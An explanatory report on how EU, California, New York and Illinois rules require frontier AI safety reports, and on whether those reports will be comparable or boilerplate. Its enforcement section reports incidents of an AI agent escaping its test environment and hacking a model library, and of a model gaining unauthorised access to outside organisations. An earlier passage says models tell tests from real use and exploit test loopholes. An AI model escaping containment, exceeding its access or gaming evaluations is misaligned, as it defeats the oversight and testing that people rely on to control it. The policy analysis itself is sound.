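# Mandatory frontier AI safety reports: will legal requirements make them comparable or formulaic?

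## From voluntary system cards to required reports

In a frontier AI safety report, a company describes the severe risks of one of its most capable AI models: what harm the model could help someone do, how the company tested for it, and what safeguards it put in place. Until 2025 companies published these reports voluntarily. Since then the European Union and three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws requiring them. The hope is that compulsory reports will arrive in time to be useful and will let readers compare different companies' models. Other compulsory disclosures, from pollution figures to the risk warnings in company accounts, give some reason for hope, but also for doubt, because a company can often satisfy a reporting rule with paragraphs that would fit any other company.

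### What developers wrote before the laws

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy for assessing and managing severe risks from all its models. The framework sets in advance which test results will trigger which safeguards, and the system card reports the results for one model. For example, if a developer's framework requires stricter filters once a model can give a beginner real help with a dangerous pathogen, the next model's system card should report how much help that model gave.

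Model cards began as a research convention, proposed in 2019 by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google. The format later spread through Hugging Face, a public library of downloadable models, where a card is a text file with a short header of structured facts. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a card's purpose as telling the people who build on a model what it can do, where it fails and what risks it carries. The sections on bias, risk and limitations remained optional, and many authors wrote little in them. Safety frameworks come from a narrower group, the largest companies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

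Companies published system cards voluntarily partly because they needed the tests for themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models before release because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A company that has already done this work can publish an account of it with little extra work, and may gain some public trust. Customer pressure looks like a weaker explanation, at least for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that a model's popularity explained less than one percent of the variation in how much safety and governance information its card provided. The developer mattered far more, so company habits probably matter more than user demand.

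Readers use these reports to make different decisions. A business choosing between models wants to know what risk each would bring into its products. A programmer adapting an open-weight model needs to know under what conditions its safeguards fail. Legislators and voters are deciding whether to regulate further, while a regulator with the power to restrict a model has to decide more quickly whether to do so.

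### Uneven and sometimes late

By 2025 the main complaint about voluntary reports was that no two were alike. *Blueprints of Trust* (September 2025) describes system cards whose sections, metrics and risk categories differed from company to company, which made comparison "exceedingly difficult" for anyone choosing between vendors. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports similar differences among the leading models of late 2025. OpenAI's document for GPT-5 had the most extensive sections on safety tests, including attacks on the model by several outside organizations and an assessment of biological risk. Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 covered the behaviour of the whole system in the most depth, with sections on cheating during training and the model's own welfare. Google's for Gemini 3 was spread across training data, architecture, sustainability and safety. The same review looked at 100 model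 cards and found technical categories in more than 90% of them, while categories critical to safety often appeared in fewer than half.

California's governor had already commissioned a study of how the state should approach the technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in June 2025, concluded that the industry had not settled on norms for transparency and that "systemic opacity" persisted in key areas. The legislature addressed this in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025. The bill's findings state that major developers have made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

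The legislature raised the objection about timing in the same finding, writing that the government and the public needed "timely and accurate information" and that only mandatory reporting would supply it. Under the voluntary system, a developer could release a model and publish the system card later, or never. SB 53 requires the developer to publish its report no later than the day it deploys the model.

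### When the duties begin

In Europe, a developer can show that it meets the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models by signing a voluntary code of practice or by some other route. Signatories must submit a Safety and Security Model Report ("Model Report") for each covered model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. The three state laws instead require developers to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model.

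The laws also cover different sets of companies. The EU's heavier duties start at models trained with 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and the states' at 10<sup>26</sup>, ten times as many. This is the order in which the duties arrive:

- 2 August 2025: the EU's rules for general-purpose models take effect, and any new model must comply from its release, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out.
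- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect in California.
- 2 August 2026: the AI Office gains its enforcement powers. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, lists among them the power to demand documents, to obtain access to a model for testing, to order corrective measures, and to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.
- 1 January 2027: New York's requirements take effect, according to the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026). So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, whose clause on transparency reports has no later date of its own.
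- 2 August 2027: the EU's deadline for models that were already on the market before August 2025.
- 1 January 2028: large developers in Illinois must have a published safety framework and begin annual independent audits.

As of December 2026, only the European and Californian duties are in force. The AI Office made its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

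### Five properties of a report

Whether the laws work depends on properties that are easy to confuse. Each has at least a rough measure.

Specificity is how far a statement names particular facts, quantities, tests or events that someone could check. The usual approximation is a count of names, dates and numbers per hundred words. This is crude, because a paragraph of addresses and version numbers scores very well, but it is better than searching for keywords. Chae and colleagues found terms about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in the documentation of 256 of their 500 models, yet many safety sections were only a disclaimer that the model "may generate harmful content". They didn't describe any tests, observed failures or conditions under which the safeguards fail.

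Boilerplate is text so general that it could appear unchanged in another company's report or in next year's. Carry-over is text that the same author repeats from one report to the next; accounting researchers call it stickiness. Text similarity can measure both. For boilerplate an analyst compares the reports of rivals, and for carry-over the successive reports of one company. A common method counts how often each word occurs in the two documents and computes

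similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the counts of word i in the first and the second document. The result is 0 if the documents share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. A newer method has a language model turn each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and then measures the distance between the lists. Chae and colleagues did this with their 500 cards, and several major developers' cards formed clusters of their own. That pattern points to house templates within companies more than to an industry-wide stock of phrases, though closeness in meaning does not prove that anyone copied a sentence.

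Two developers' results are comparable if both measured and reported the same thing in the same way, so that readers can set them side by side. One way to score comparability is to divide the number of tests both developers ran under the same protocol (the same questions, tools, number of attempts and scoring) by the total number of distinct tests in the two reports. If one developer reports twelve tests, another reports nine, and three match, the score is 3 / (12 + 9 − 3), or one-sixth.

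A report is timely if it reaches its readers by the time they need to act on it. The simplest measure is the number of days from the model's release to the report's publication. A report published on the day of release is soon enough for a business deciding whether to buy, but too late for an official who might have objected to the release.

An invented case shows how the measures behave. A developer releases Model K on 1 April 2026 and publishes its report on 22 April. In March an outside laboratory had tested whether the model gives beginners useful help with biology. The developer could describe the test like this:

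> We rigorously tested the new model for biological risk with outside experts and found that, with appropriate safeguards, the risk remains acceptable.

Or like this:

> In March 2026, Harrow Biosecurity gave the 60-question Marlow Test to 40 volunteer biology students. The 20 who used Model K averaged 41 percent, and the 20 who used only a web search engine averaged 33 percent. Our limit for release without extra safeguards is a gap of 15 percentage points.

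The generic sentence has 25 words and the specific one has 50. Suppose the developer repeats the test in February 2027 on its next model, Model L, and students using the model now average 52 percent, compared with 34 percent for the others. For simplicity, similarity in the table means the share of words that stay the same.

| Measure | Generic sentence | Specific sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity: names, dates and numbers per 100 words | 0 | 22 (three names, one date, seven numbers) |
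| Carry-over: words that can stay in the 2027 report | 25 of 25 | 45 of 50 |
| Boilerplate: words a rival could use truthfully | 25 of 25 | 47 of 50 if it bought the same test in the same month and set the same limit; few otherwise |
| Comparability | None, as it names no test | Comparable with any rival that ran the Marlow Test in the same way |
| Timeliness: days from release to report | 21 | 21 |

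The two sentences differ clearly in specificity but little in carry-over, which is 100% for the generic sentence and 90% for the specific one. A program that flags repeated text would flag both. But the five words that change in the specific sentence are the month, the year, the model's letter and the two averages, and from them the reader can see that the gap has grown from 8 points to 18 and has passed the company's own limit. The generic sentence could appear unchanged in the 2027 report, and nobody outside the company would learn that the gap had grown. Similarity scores are therefore hard to interpret unless someone also checks which words changed.

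The specific sentence also gives readers enough detail to challenge it, an advantage that no score in the table captures. They could object that twenty people in each group is a small sample and that an 8-point difference might be chance. The date also shows that the test came before the release, which the generic sentence doesn't make clear.

### The same headings or the same test

"Standardized" can refer to a report's form or to its measurements. Standardized form means that every report has the same headings in the same order, or the same file format, which helps a reader find the paragraph on biological risk in each one. Standardized measurement means that every developer runs the same test under the same conditions and reports the result in the same unit. Readers need standardized measurement to subtract one company's figure from another's. If a rival of the invented developer asked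 its model 300 multiple-choice questions, with no students involved, and reported a score of 72 percent, its statement would be as specific as the one about the Marlow Test and could appear under an identical heading, but the two results would have no common scale.

The new rules largely standardize the form of reports. The EU code contains a Model Documentation Form with fixed categories, including licensing, technical specifications, intended uses and datasets. Illinois requires developers to supply the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, so software can collect them, but their contents may not be comparable. California's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but according to a State Assembly committee analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and only requires developers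 to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer may even meet this requirement with its existing system card, whatever its format.

Training compute is one quantity for which the state laws define a unit and a counting method. Developers must count the operations used in both the original training run and later fine-tuning. The total determines who has to report, but the transparency report itself does not have to include it.

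One risk of standard forms is that readers can mistake a completed form for a completed investigation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a common structure for documenting AI tests, including a score for how complete each record is. It warns that developers may present a high score as proof of good testing when it shows only that the paperwork is complete. Standard forms also encourage boilerplate, because developers can fill each required section with generic sentences.

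With a common test, by contrast, nearly all the wording repeats from report to report, as it did in the Marlow sentence, and only the results change. So a report can be highly standardized and still contain almost no boilerplate, because the fixed wording shows that the numbers mean the same thing each time, and the numbers give readers new information.

Common tests can become less reliable over time, however. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Two developers could therefore follow the same protocol and publish comparable scores that both understate the danger.

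## The EU code's Model Report

The Model Report is the most detailed of the new reports and the least public. It comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which 13 independent experts drafted and the European Commission released in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Model Report is part of the safety and security chapter, the only one that deals with systemic risk, which is the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.

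### A voluntary way to meet a binding duty

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of any model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A provider that wants to rely on the code to show compliance can sign it at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

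Companies sign mainly to make dealing with the regulator easier. Those that decline lose the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

The European Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and, as TechInformed reported, complained of "overreach" in the code. Many of the 21 will probably never file a Model Report, because the safety chapter is optional for companies that don't develop models with systemic risk.

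Meta refused to sign any part of the code, saying it restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). TechInformed found no Chinese developer among the early signatories, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the Commission's list. Article 55 still applies to these companies if they offer a covered model in Europe, but they don't have to follow the code's format. So even the AI Office cannot count on getting a Model Report from every frontier developer.

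### What the report has to contain

Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the code set out the contents of a Model Report, Measure 7.6 covers updates, and Measure 7.7 covers delivery. A developer can meet some of these requirements only with facts about the specific model, but could meet others with sentences that a rival might also use.

| Measure | Needs facts about this model | General wording could be enough |
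|---|---|---|
| 7.1 Description | The system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation); topics it should refuse; differences between versions | "High-level description" of design, training and capabilities |
| 7.2 Reasons for proceeding | Details of the safety margins; conditions that would undo the justification, if the developer makes them measurable | How the company reached its decision |
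| 7.3 Risk assessment | All relevant test results, with methods; at least five random samples from each test | Risk estimates such as "moderate"; plans for the next six months |
| 7.4 External reports | Available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers | Reasons for using no outside evaluator |
| 7.5 Wider changes in risk | New training methods or designs, if the developer has any | A statement that nothing material has changed |
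| 7.6 Updates | Version number, date and changelog | Reasons for the update |
| 7.7 Delivery | An unredacted copy for the AI Office | Nothing |

The requirement to report test results is the hardest to meet with boilerplate. If the developer of the invented Model K had signed the code, it would have to back up its sentence about having "rigorously tested" the model with outside experts by reporting how the students with the model scored against those without it, how the laboratory marked their answers, and what the testers did to draw out the model's full ability (elicitation).

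The developer would then have to attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These help a reader interpret a score. A model may do badly because it lacks the knowledge, because it refused to answer or because the test software crashed, and the samples often show which. They are also hard to reuse in later reports, since they have to come from the model being tested.

Five random samples can easily miss less frequent problems, though. They would miss a problem that occurs in half of all test runs only 3% of the time (0.5<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.03), but would miss one that occurs in a tenth of runs 59% of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.59). The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, so the value of this rule depends partly on how often it does.

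Measure 7.2 could be just as informative, but a developer can more easily satisfy it with vague wording. The developer has to justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. For Model K, one condition might be a gap of more than 15 percentage points between the two groups of students. If a later test found a gap of 18 points, the developer would have to update its report. But the developer could instead write that its justification would fail if the model's capabilities changed materially, and then keep disputing whether they had. The code requires the risk levels in a safety framework to be measurable, but doesn't require the same of these conditions.

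The risk estimates are weaker still. A signatory must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, and Samwald and colleagues give three acceptable formats: a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair of phrases such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", or a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. Two developers could both write "moderate" when one has in mind a probability a hundred times higher than the other. The argument for allowing words is that nobody has good data on the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack, and a made-up percentage could mislead readers more than a word would.

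The code also lets a developer refer to its earlier reports instead of repeating them, and the developer need not redo any part of an earlier assessment that is "still appropriate". This saves work for developers and officials, but officials then have to judge whether a test of last year's model provides any evidence about this year's.

Two companies' results may still not be comparable, however specific they are. Every signatory must assess the same four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But the code doesn't specify which tests to use. It calls for "state-of-the-art" evaluations and lists possible methods, from question sets to trials with volunteers, so one developer could report on the Marlow Test and another on 300 multiple-choice questions. Outside evaluators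 could reduce the problem by running the same test on several companies' models. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers the qualifications and independence they should have, and the AI Office has held a workshop on the subject.

### A framework that anyone may copy

Companies could also become easier to compare if they started from the same text. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, has written one for them, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It is written from the perspective of an imaginary developer that wants to comply with both the EU code and California's SB 53. It is in the public domain, so any company may copy it. A key marks which passages come from the code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. As a safety framework, it sets the risk levels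 that the developer then judges each model against in its Model Report.

Parts of the example would make reports much easier to compare. For cyberattacks, it sets a risk level that a model reaches when it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. If two developers adopted this level and used the same challenges, readers could see how close each model was to it.

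Most of the text is more general. Almost any company could truthfully say that it reviews risks to public health and safety, uses data from incidents, and takes account of information from regulators, as the imaginary developer does. Many of the details that would set one company apart are replaced by notes in brackets. For instance, the developer will run quick tests each time the effective computing power behind a model doubles, but the user has to add the justification. In the August 2025 version, METR also left the risk level for harmful manipulation blank, so developers got no common definition for one of the code's four risks.

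METR warns against adopting the example text as is. It considers the text neither state of the art nor sufficient to reduce risks to acceptable levels. The code requires a state-of-the-art framework, so by METR's account, a developer that copied the example unchanged would not meet that requirement.

Copied thresholds can also go out of date together. The August version sets one risk level for models that can complete, half the time, machine learning projects that take experts eight hours or more. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on its newer, harder tasks. The tasks differ, but the best models have probably passed the eight-hour level. A developer still using that level would need to add a higher one, because the code requires at least one risk level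 that the model has not reached.

Shared drafting is therefore most useful for definitions and thresholds, as long as someone keeps them current. Companies that share descriptions of their procedures gain little except uniform text.

### When the report arrives

A signatory must write the Model Report before it places a model on the market, and must give the AI Office access to the report by the time of release. The code requires no waiting period between access and release, so the office may not receive the report until release day.

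A developer may also delay the full report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. In the meantime it has to send an interim report with its reasons for finding the risks acceptable and any material changes in the wider risk landscape. The test results, random samples and outside evaluators' reports can come with the full report, so until then the office would have the developer's argument without most of the evidence for it.

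After releasing a model, a signatory must update its report if it has reason to think the report's justification no longer holds, for example because of a serious incident. If it deliberately changes the model, it must finish the update before putting the changed version on the market. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update, then five business days to deliver it after approving it internally. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months.

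Six months is a long time at the current pace of progress. METR's November study measured time horizons: a model's time horizon is the length of task, counted in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. METR found that these horizons double about every 3.6 months, so over *t* months they grow by a factor of

2<sup>t / 3.6</sup>.

Over six months, this gives a factor of 2<sup>1.67</sup>, or about 3.2. If the best public model could manage 27-hour tasks at one update, the best model six months later would manage tasks of about 86 hours. The three-week delay matters much less because horizons grow by about 14% in that time.

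This growth happens mostly from one model to the next. An unaltered model keeps roughly the same abilities, and the code waives the six-monthly update when its abilities haven't changed. Each new model needs its own report on release, so frequent releases mean frequent reports. The larger gap comes before release, when a company may use a much stronger model internally for months without having to send the AI Office a Model Report on it. Measure 7.3 covers this period only partly, through a high-level description of how the developer's future models may differ from its current ones.

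The pace also makes it harder to compare companies. If one developer's report is five months older than a rival's, METR's rate alone would produce a 2.6-fold difference in time horizon between two equally advanced companies. Anyone comparing Model Reports therefore has to look at the dates as closely as the scores. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so its figures may be a poor guide to how fast biological or manipulation risks are changing.

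### The public version

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, and must treat it as confidential under the AI Act. A developer may deliver the report through a public link, but Measure 10.2 only requires it to publish a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The summary must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards. The developer may leave out anything that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The developer could therefore omit the full results, the random samples and the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold, which are the parts hardest to write as boilerplate. A few general paragraphs might be enough for the rest.

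A "similarly safe or safer model" needs no public summary at all. The developer has to compare such a model with a reference model and meet three conditions for each risk:

- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
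- It knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

A reference model has normally gone through the code's full assessment. A model that predates the code's publication can also serve as one if the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The exemption makes sense for small variants of existing models. New frontier models should rarely qualify, since they usually score higher than their predecessors on the benchmarks.

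Measure 10.2 sets no format for the summaries and creates no register of them, which makes it hard to find out who has published one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all signatories, had published long system cards by late 2025 that contain the kind of results a summary should describe. But only someone who has seen the confidential Model Report can tell whether a system card summarizes it fairly or leaves out the worst findings.

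Confidentiality lets a developer explain how testers got round its safeguards without teaching criminals to do the same. It also gives the developer less reason to polish the report, since customers will never see it. But customers, researchers and legislators cannot use the more informative version, or correct the AI Office if it misreads a report. Outside evaluators partly remedy this. The code requires signatories to give some of them free access to their most capable models, unless a model counts as similarly safe or safer. In most cases, a company cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

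### How the AI Office has used its powers

Because so little is public, the value of Model Reports depends heavily on the AI Office's ability to read them. Some time before the enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The office can also consult a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

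The office prefers to start by talking with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" with them "a first tool of choice", and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. The office had held such talks for a year before it could compel anyone to answer. The talks are useful because an official who finds a vague paragraph can ask the developer what it means. They could also make reports more comparable, if officials urged every company to run the same tests. But the talks are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials do this or settle for something different with each company.

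In August 2026, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information to only some developers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with others. It asked how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It separately sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, including some that had not published the training data summary the Act requires.

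A complete Model Report should already cover security and evaluators' access, so the recipients of the requests may have included developers that had filed no report or an incomplete one. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, says the office was very cooperative before August and takes the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents ready. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine.

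The office can also check a developer's claims against the model itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, on how companies must give the Commission technical access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts. If officials doubted a score in a Model Report, they could have the test run again.

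Two incidents in the summer of 2026 led the European Commission to take a tougher tone. An OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the public model library. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel to discuss models escaping human control.

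Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. This suggests the office is willing to reject inadequate documents, though it is unclear whether those the companies submitted included Model Reports.

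The investigation may also test how early the AI Office can act. According to Constantin, lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research and so does not cover models during testing. If they are right, the office could demand every result and sample for a model on the market but would have little authority over the same model while it was still being tested.

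## Transparency reports under California, New York and Illinois law

Developers send the Model Report to the AI Office in confidence. They publish the transparency reports required by the three states on their websites, but these reports contain much less. The California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 calls the bill a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. New York and Illinois then based their laws largely on California's text.

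### What the report must contain

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets different duties for developers of different sizes. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

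By the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, a frontier developer of any size must publish:

- its website address and a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date, languages and types of output, such as text or images;
- the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use.

A large frontier developer must add summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its safety framework;
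- the results of those assessments;
- how far outside evaluators took part;
- any other steps it took to follow the framework for this model.

The basic items are brief and don't show how dangerous a model is, so any evidence about risk has to come from the four summaries, which smaller developers don't have to write.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Harmful manipulation, which every signatory of the EU code must assess, is not a separate category. The definition also excludes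 information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

Developers have some influence over when they must report. The requirement applies when they deploy a model, which means making it available to third parties, but access mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. A company can therefore use a model internally for months, and let outside testers try it, before it has to publish anything. Each large developer also explains in its own safety framework how it decides whether a modified model has changed enough to need a new report, so two companies could make the same change and only one might have to publish a new report.

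### Why vague wording is safer

SB 53 lets developers choose the tests and format, and a system card can serve as the report. The act encourages developers to follow industry best practice but does not require it. It does not define "summary", so each large developer decides how much of a result to report.

The rules on redaction are stricter. A developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It then has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. But a developer that leaves an awkward finding out of its summary has redacted nothing, so it probably doesn't have to explain the omission.

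The act also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers may not mislead the public about whether they follow their safety frameworks, either. The act exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so sincere belief alone does not excuse a careless claim.

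Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and only against a large developer. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general can seek it when a developer fails to publish a compliant document, makes a false statement, doesn't report a serious incident or doesn't follow its own safety framework. The 2026 dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex is about the duty to follow the framework.

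The hypothetical Model L illustrates how these rules treat different kinds of text. Students who used it beat the comparison group by 18 percentage points, exceeding the developer's 15-point limit for release without extra safeguards. In this example, the developer still releases the model without those safeguards.

If the company publishes no report, it has plainly broken the law. If it writes that the gap was 8 points, the attorney general can check that figure against the laboratory's records and prove it false. If it writes only that the risk "remains acceptable", the case depends on its safety framework. If the framework contains the 15-point limit, the release itself is a violation and the statement is probably misleading. But if the framework says only that the company will release models whose risks it considers acceptable, the attorney general has no number to compare with the result,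 which makes the report hard to challenge.

Every figure a developer publishes gives the attorney general something to check, so a cautious lawyer may advise publishing fewer. Vague wording still carries some risk, because the act requires a summary of results and the attorney general could argue that a report without results does not comply. A detailed record of a test also helps a company show that it acted reasonably. But no California agency has the power to define how much detail a summary needs, so a court would have to decide.

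The penalty is also small relative to large developers' revenue. One million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, it is 0.01%, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $300 million. Several violations could add up to more, but the act has no rule for counting them. For most large developers, bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit would probably matter more than the penalty.

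### Confidential summaries of internal use

California covers internal use before release, which the EU code largely omits. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. New York and Illinois have the same rule, except that the state must agree to any other schedule.

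The public never sees these summaries, because the act exempts them from California's public records law and restricts access to staff who need to know what is in them. As with the Model Report, confidentiality lets a developer be candid, but it also prevents anyone outside the agency from noticing if the text is the same every quarter.

These summaries could reach officials before a release, which a transparency report rarely will. But the act doesn't let the office demand the evidence behind a summary or order a company to change anything in response. The duty also covers only assessments the company has made. A developer's safety framework must describe how it assesses risks from internal use, but the developer chooses the method and how often to apply it. At the pace METR measured, even quarterly summaries can be out of date.

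### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act of June 2025 would have required reasonable safety protocols and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

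Hochul signed the amendments, Senate Bill 8828, on 27 March 2026. They replaced the RAISE Act's rules with text close to California's. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists the same contents for transparency reports as California's SB 53, almost word for word. It requires more in the safety framework, where large developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, a phrase that SB 53 omits.

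New York's law may matter more for the regulator it creates than for what it requires reports to contain. The act sets up an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office can write rules, including additional requirements to report or publish information. No California agency has similar powers. The state's Office of Emergency Services can make rules only about accepting federal standards for incident reports, and its Department of Technology can only recommend changes to definitions such as "frontier model".

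The New York office could therefore probably define what a summary must include, or require developers to present results in a common table. It is less clear whether the office could make every developer run the same test, because the act mentions extra reporting but not extra testing. Even requiring developers to state the number of attempts, the tools and the scoring method would help readers tell which results they can compare.

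New York also requires each large developer to file a statement of its owners and contacts every two years, and the office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. Readers can use the list to see which companies' reports to look for. Illinois will publish a similar list, but SB 53 doesn't require one.

The Illinois law, Senate Bill 315, goes furthest towards checking what companies write. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. An early version of California's SB 53 included audits from 2030, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, but the enacted text has none. New York dropped its audit clause during the final negotiations, according to MultiState's *New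 York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

From 2028, the Illinois act requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year. The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, and any other material it reasonably needs. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a short summary of the findings.

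NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. Under the act, the audit must also cover the rules on transparency reports and false statements. If a developer reported an 8-point gap when the laboratory had found 18, an auditor with the laboratory's records could discover the discrepancy, while an ordinary reader could not. But a developer could still pass its audit if it set a limit of 50 points or wrote its summary in general terms.

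Illinois also intends its machine-readable summaries to make claims about models easier to verify. Software could use them to compare a company's wording across models or to find reports without figures.

The Illinois law requires transparency reports a year before it requires large developers to have a safety framework, even though the reports must summarize assessments made under that framework. This should cause few problems, because California already requires the same companies to have a framework.

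### One document for four regimes

The state laws have nearly identical contents and deadlines, while the EU demands more evidence and shares less of it with the public.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of reporting | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Training compute | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Over 10<sup>25</sup> |
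| Main items on risk | Summaries of assessments, results, outside evaluators' role and framework steps | Same as California | Same, in machine-readable form | All relevant results with methods and samples; reasons for accepting the risk; outside reports |
| Audience | Public | Public | Public | AI Office; public summary only where necessary |
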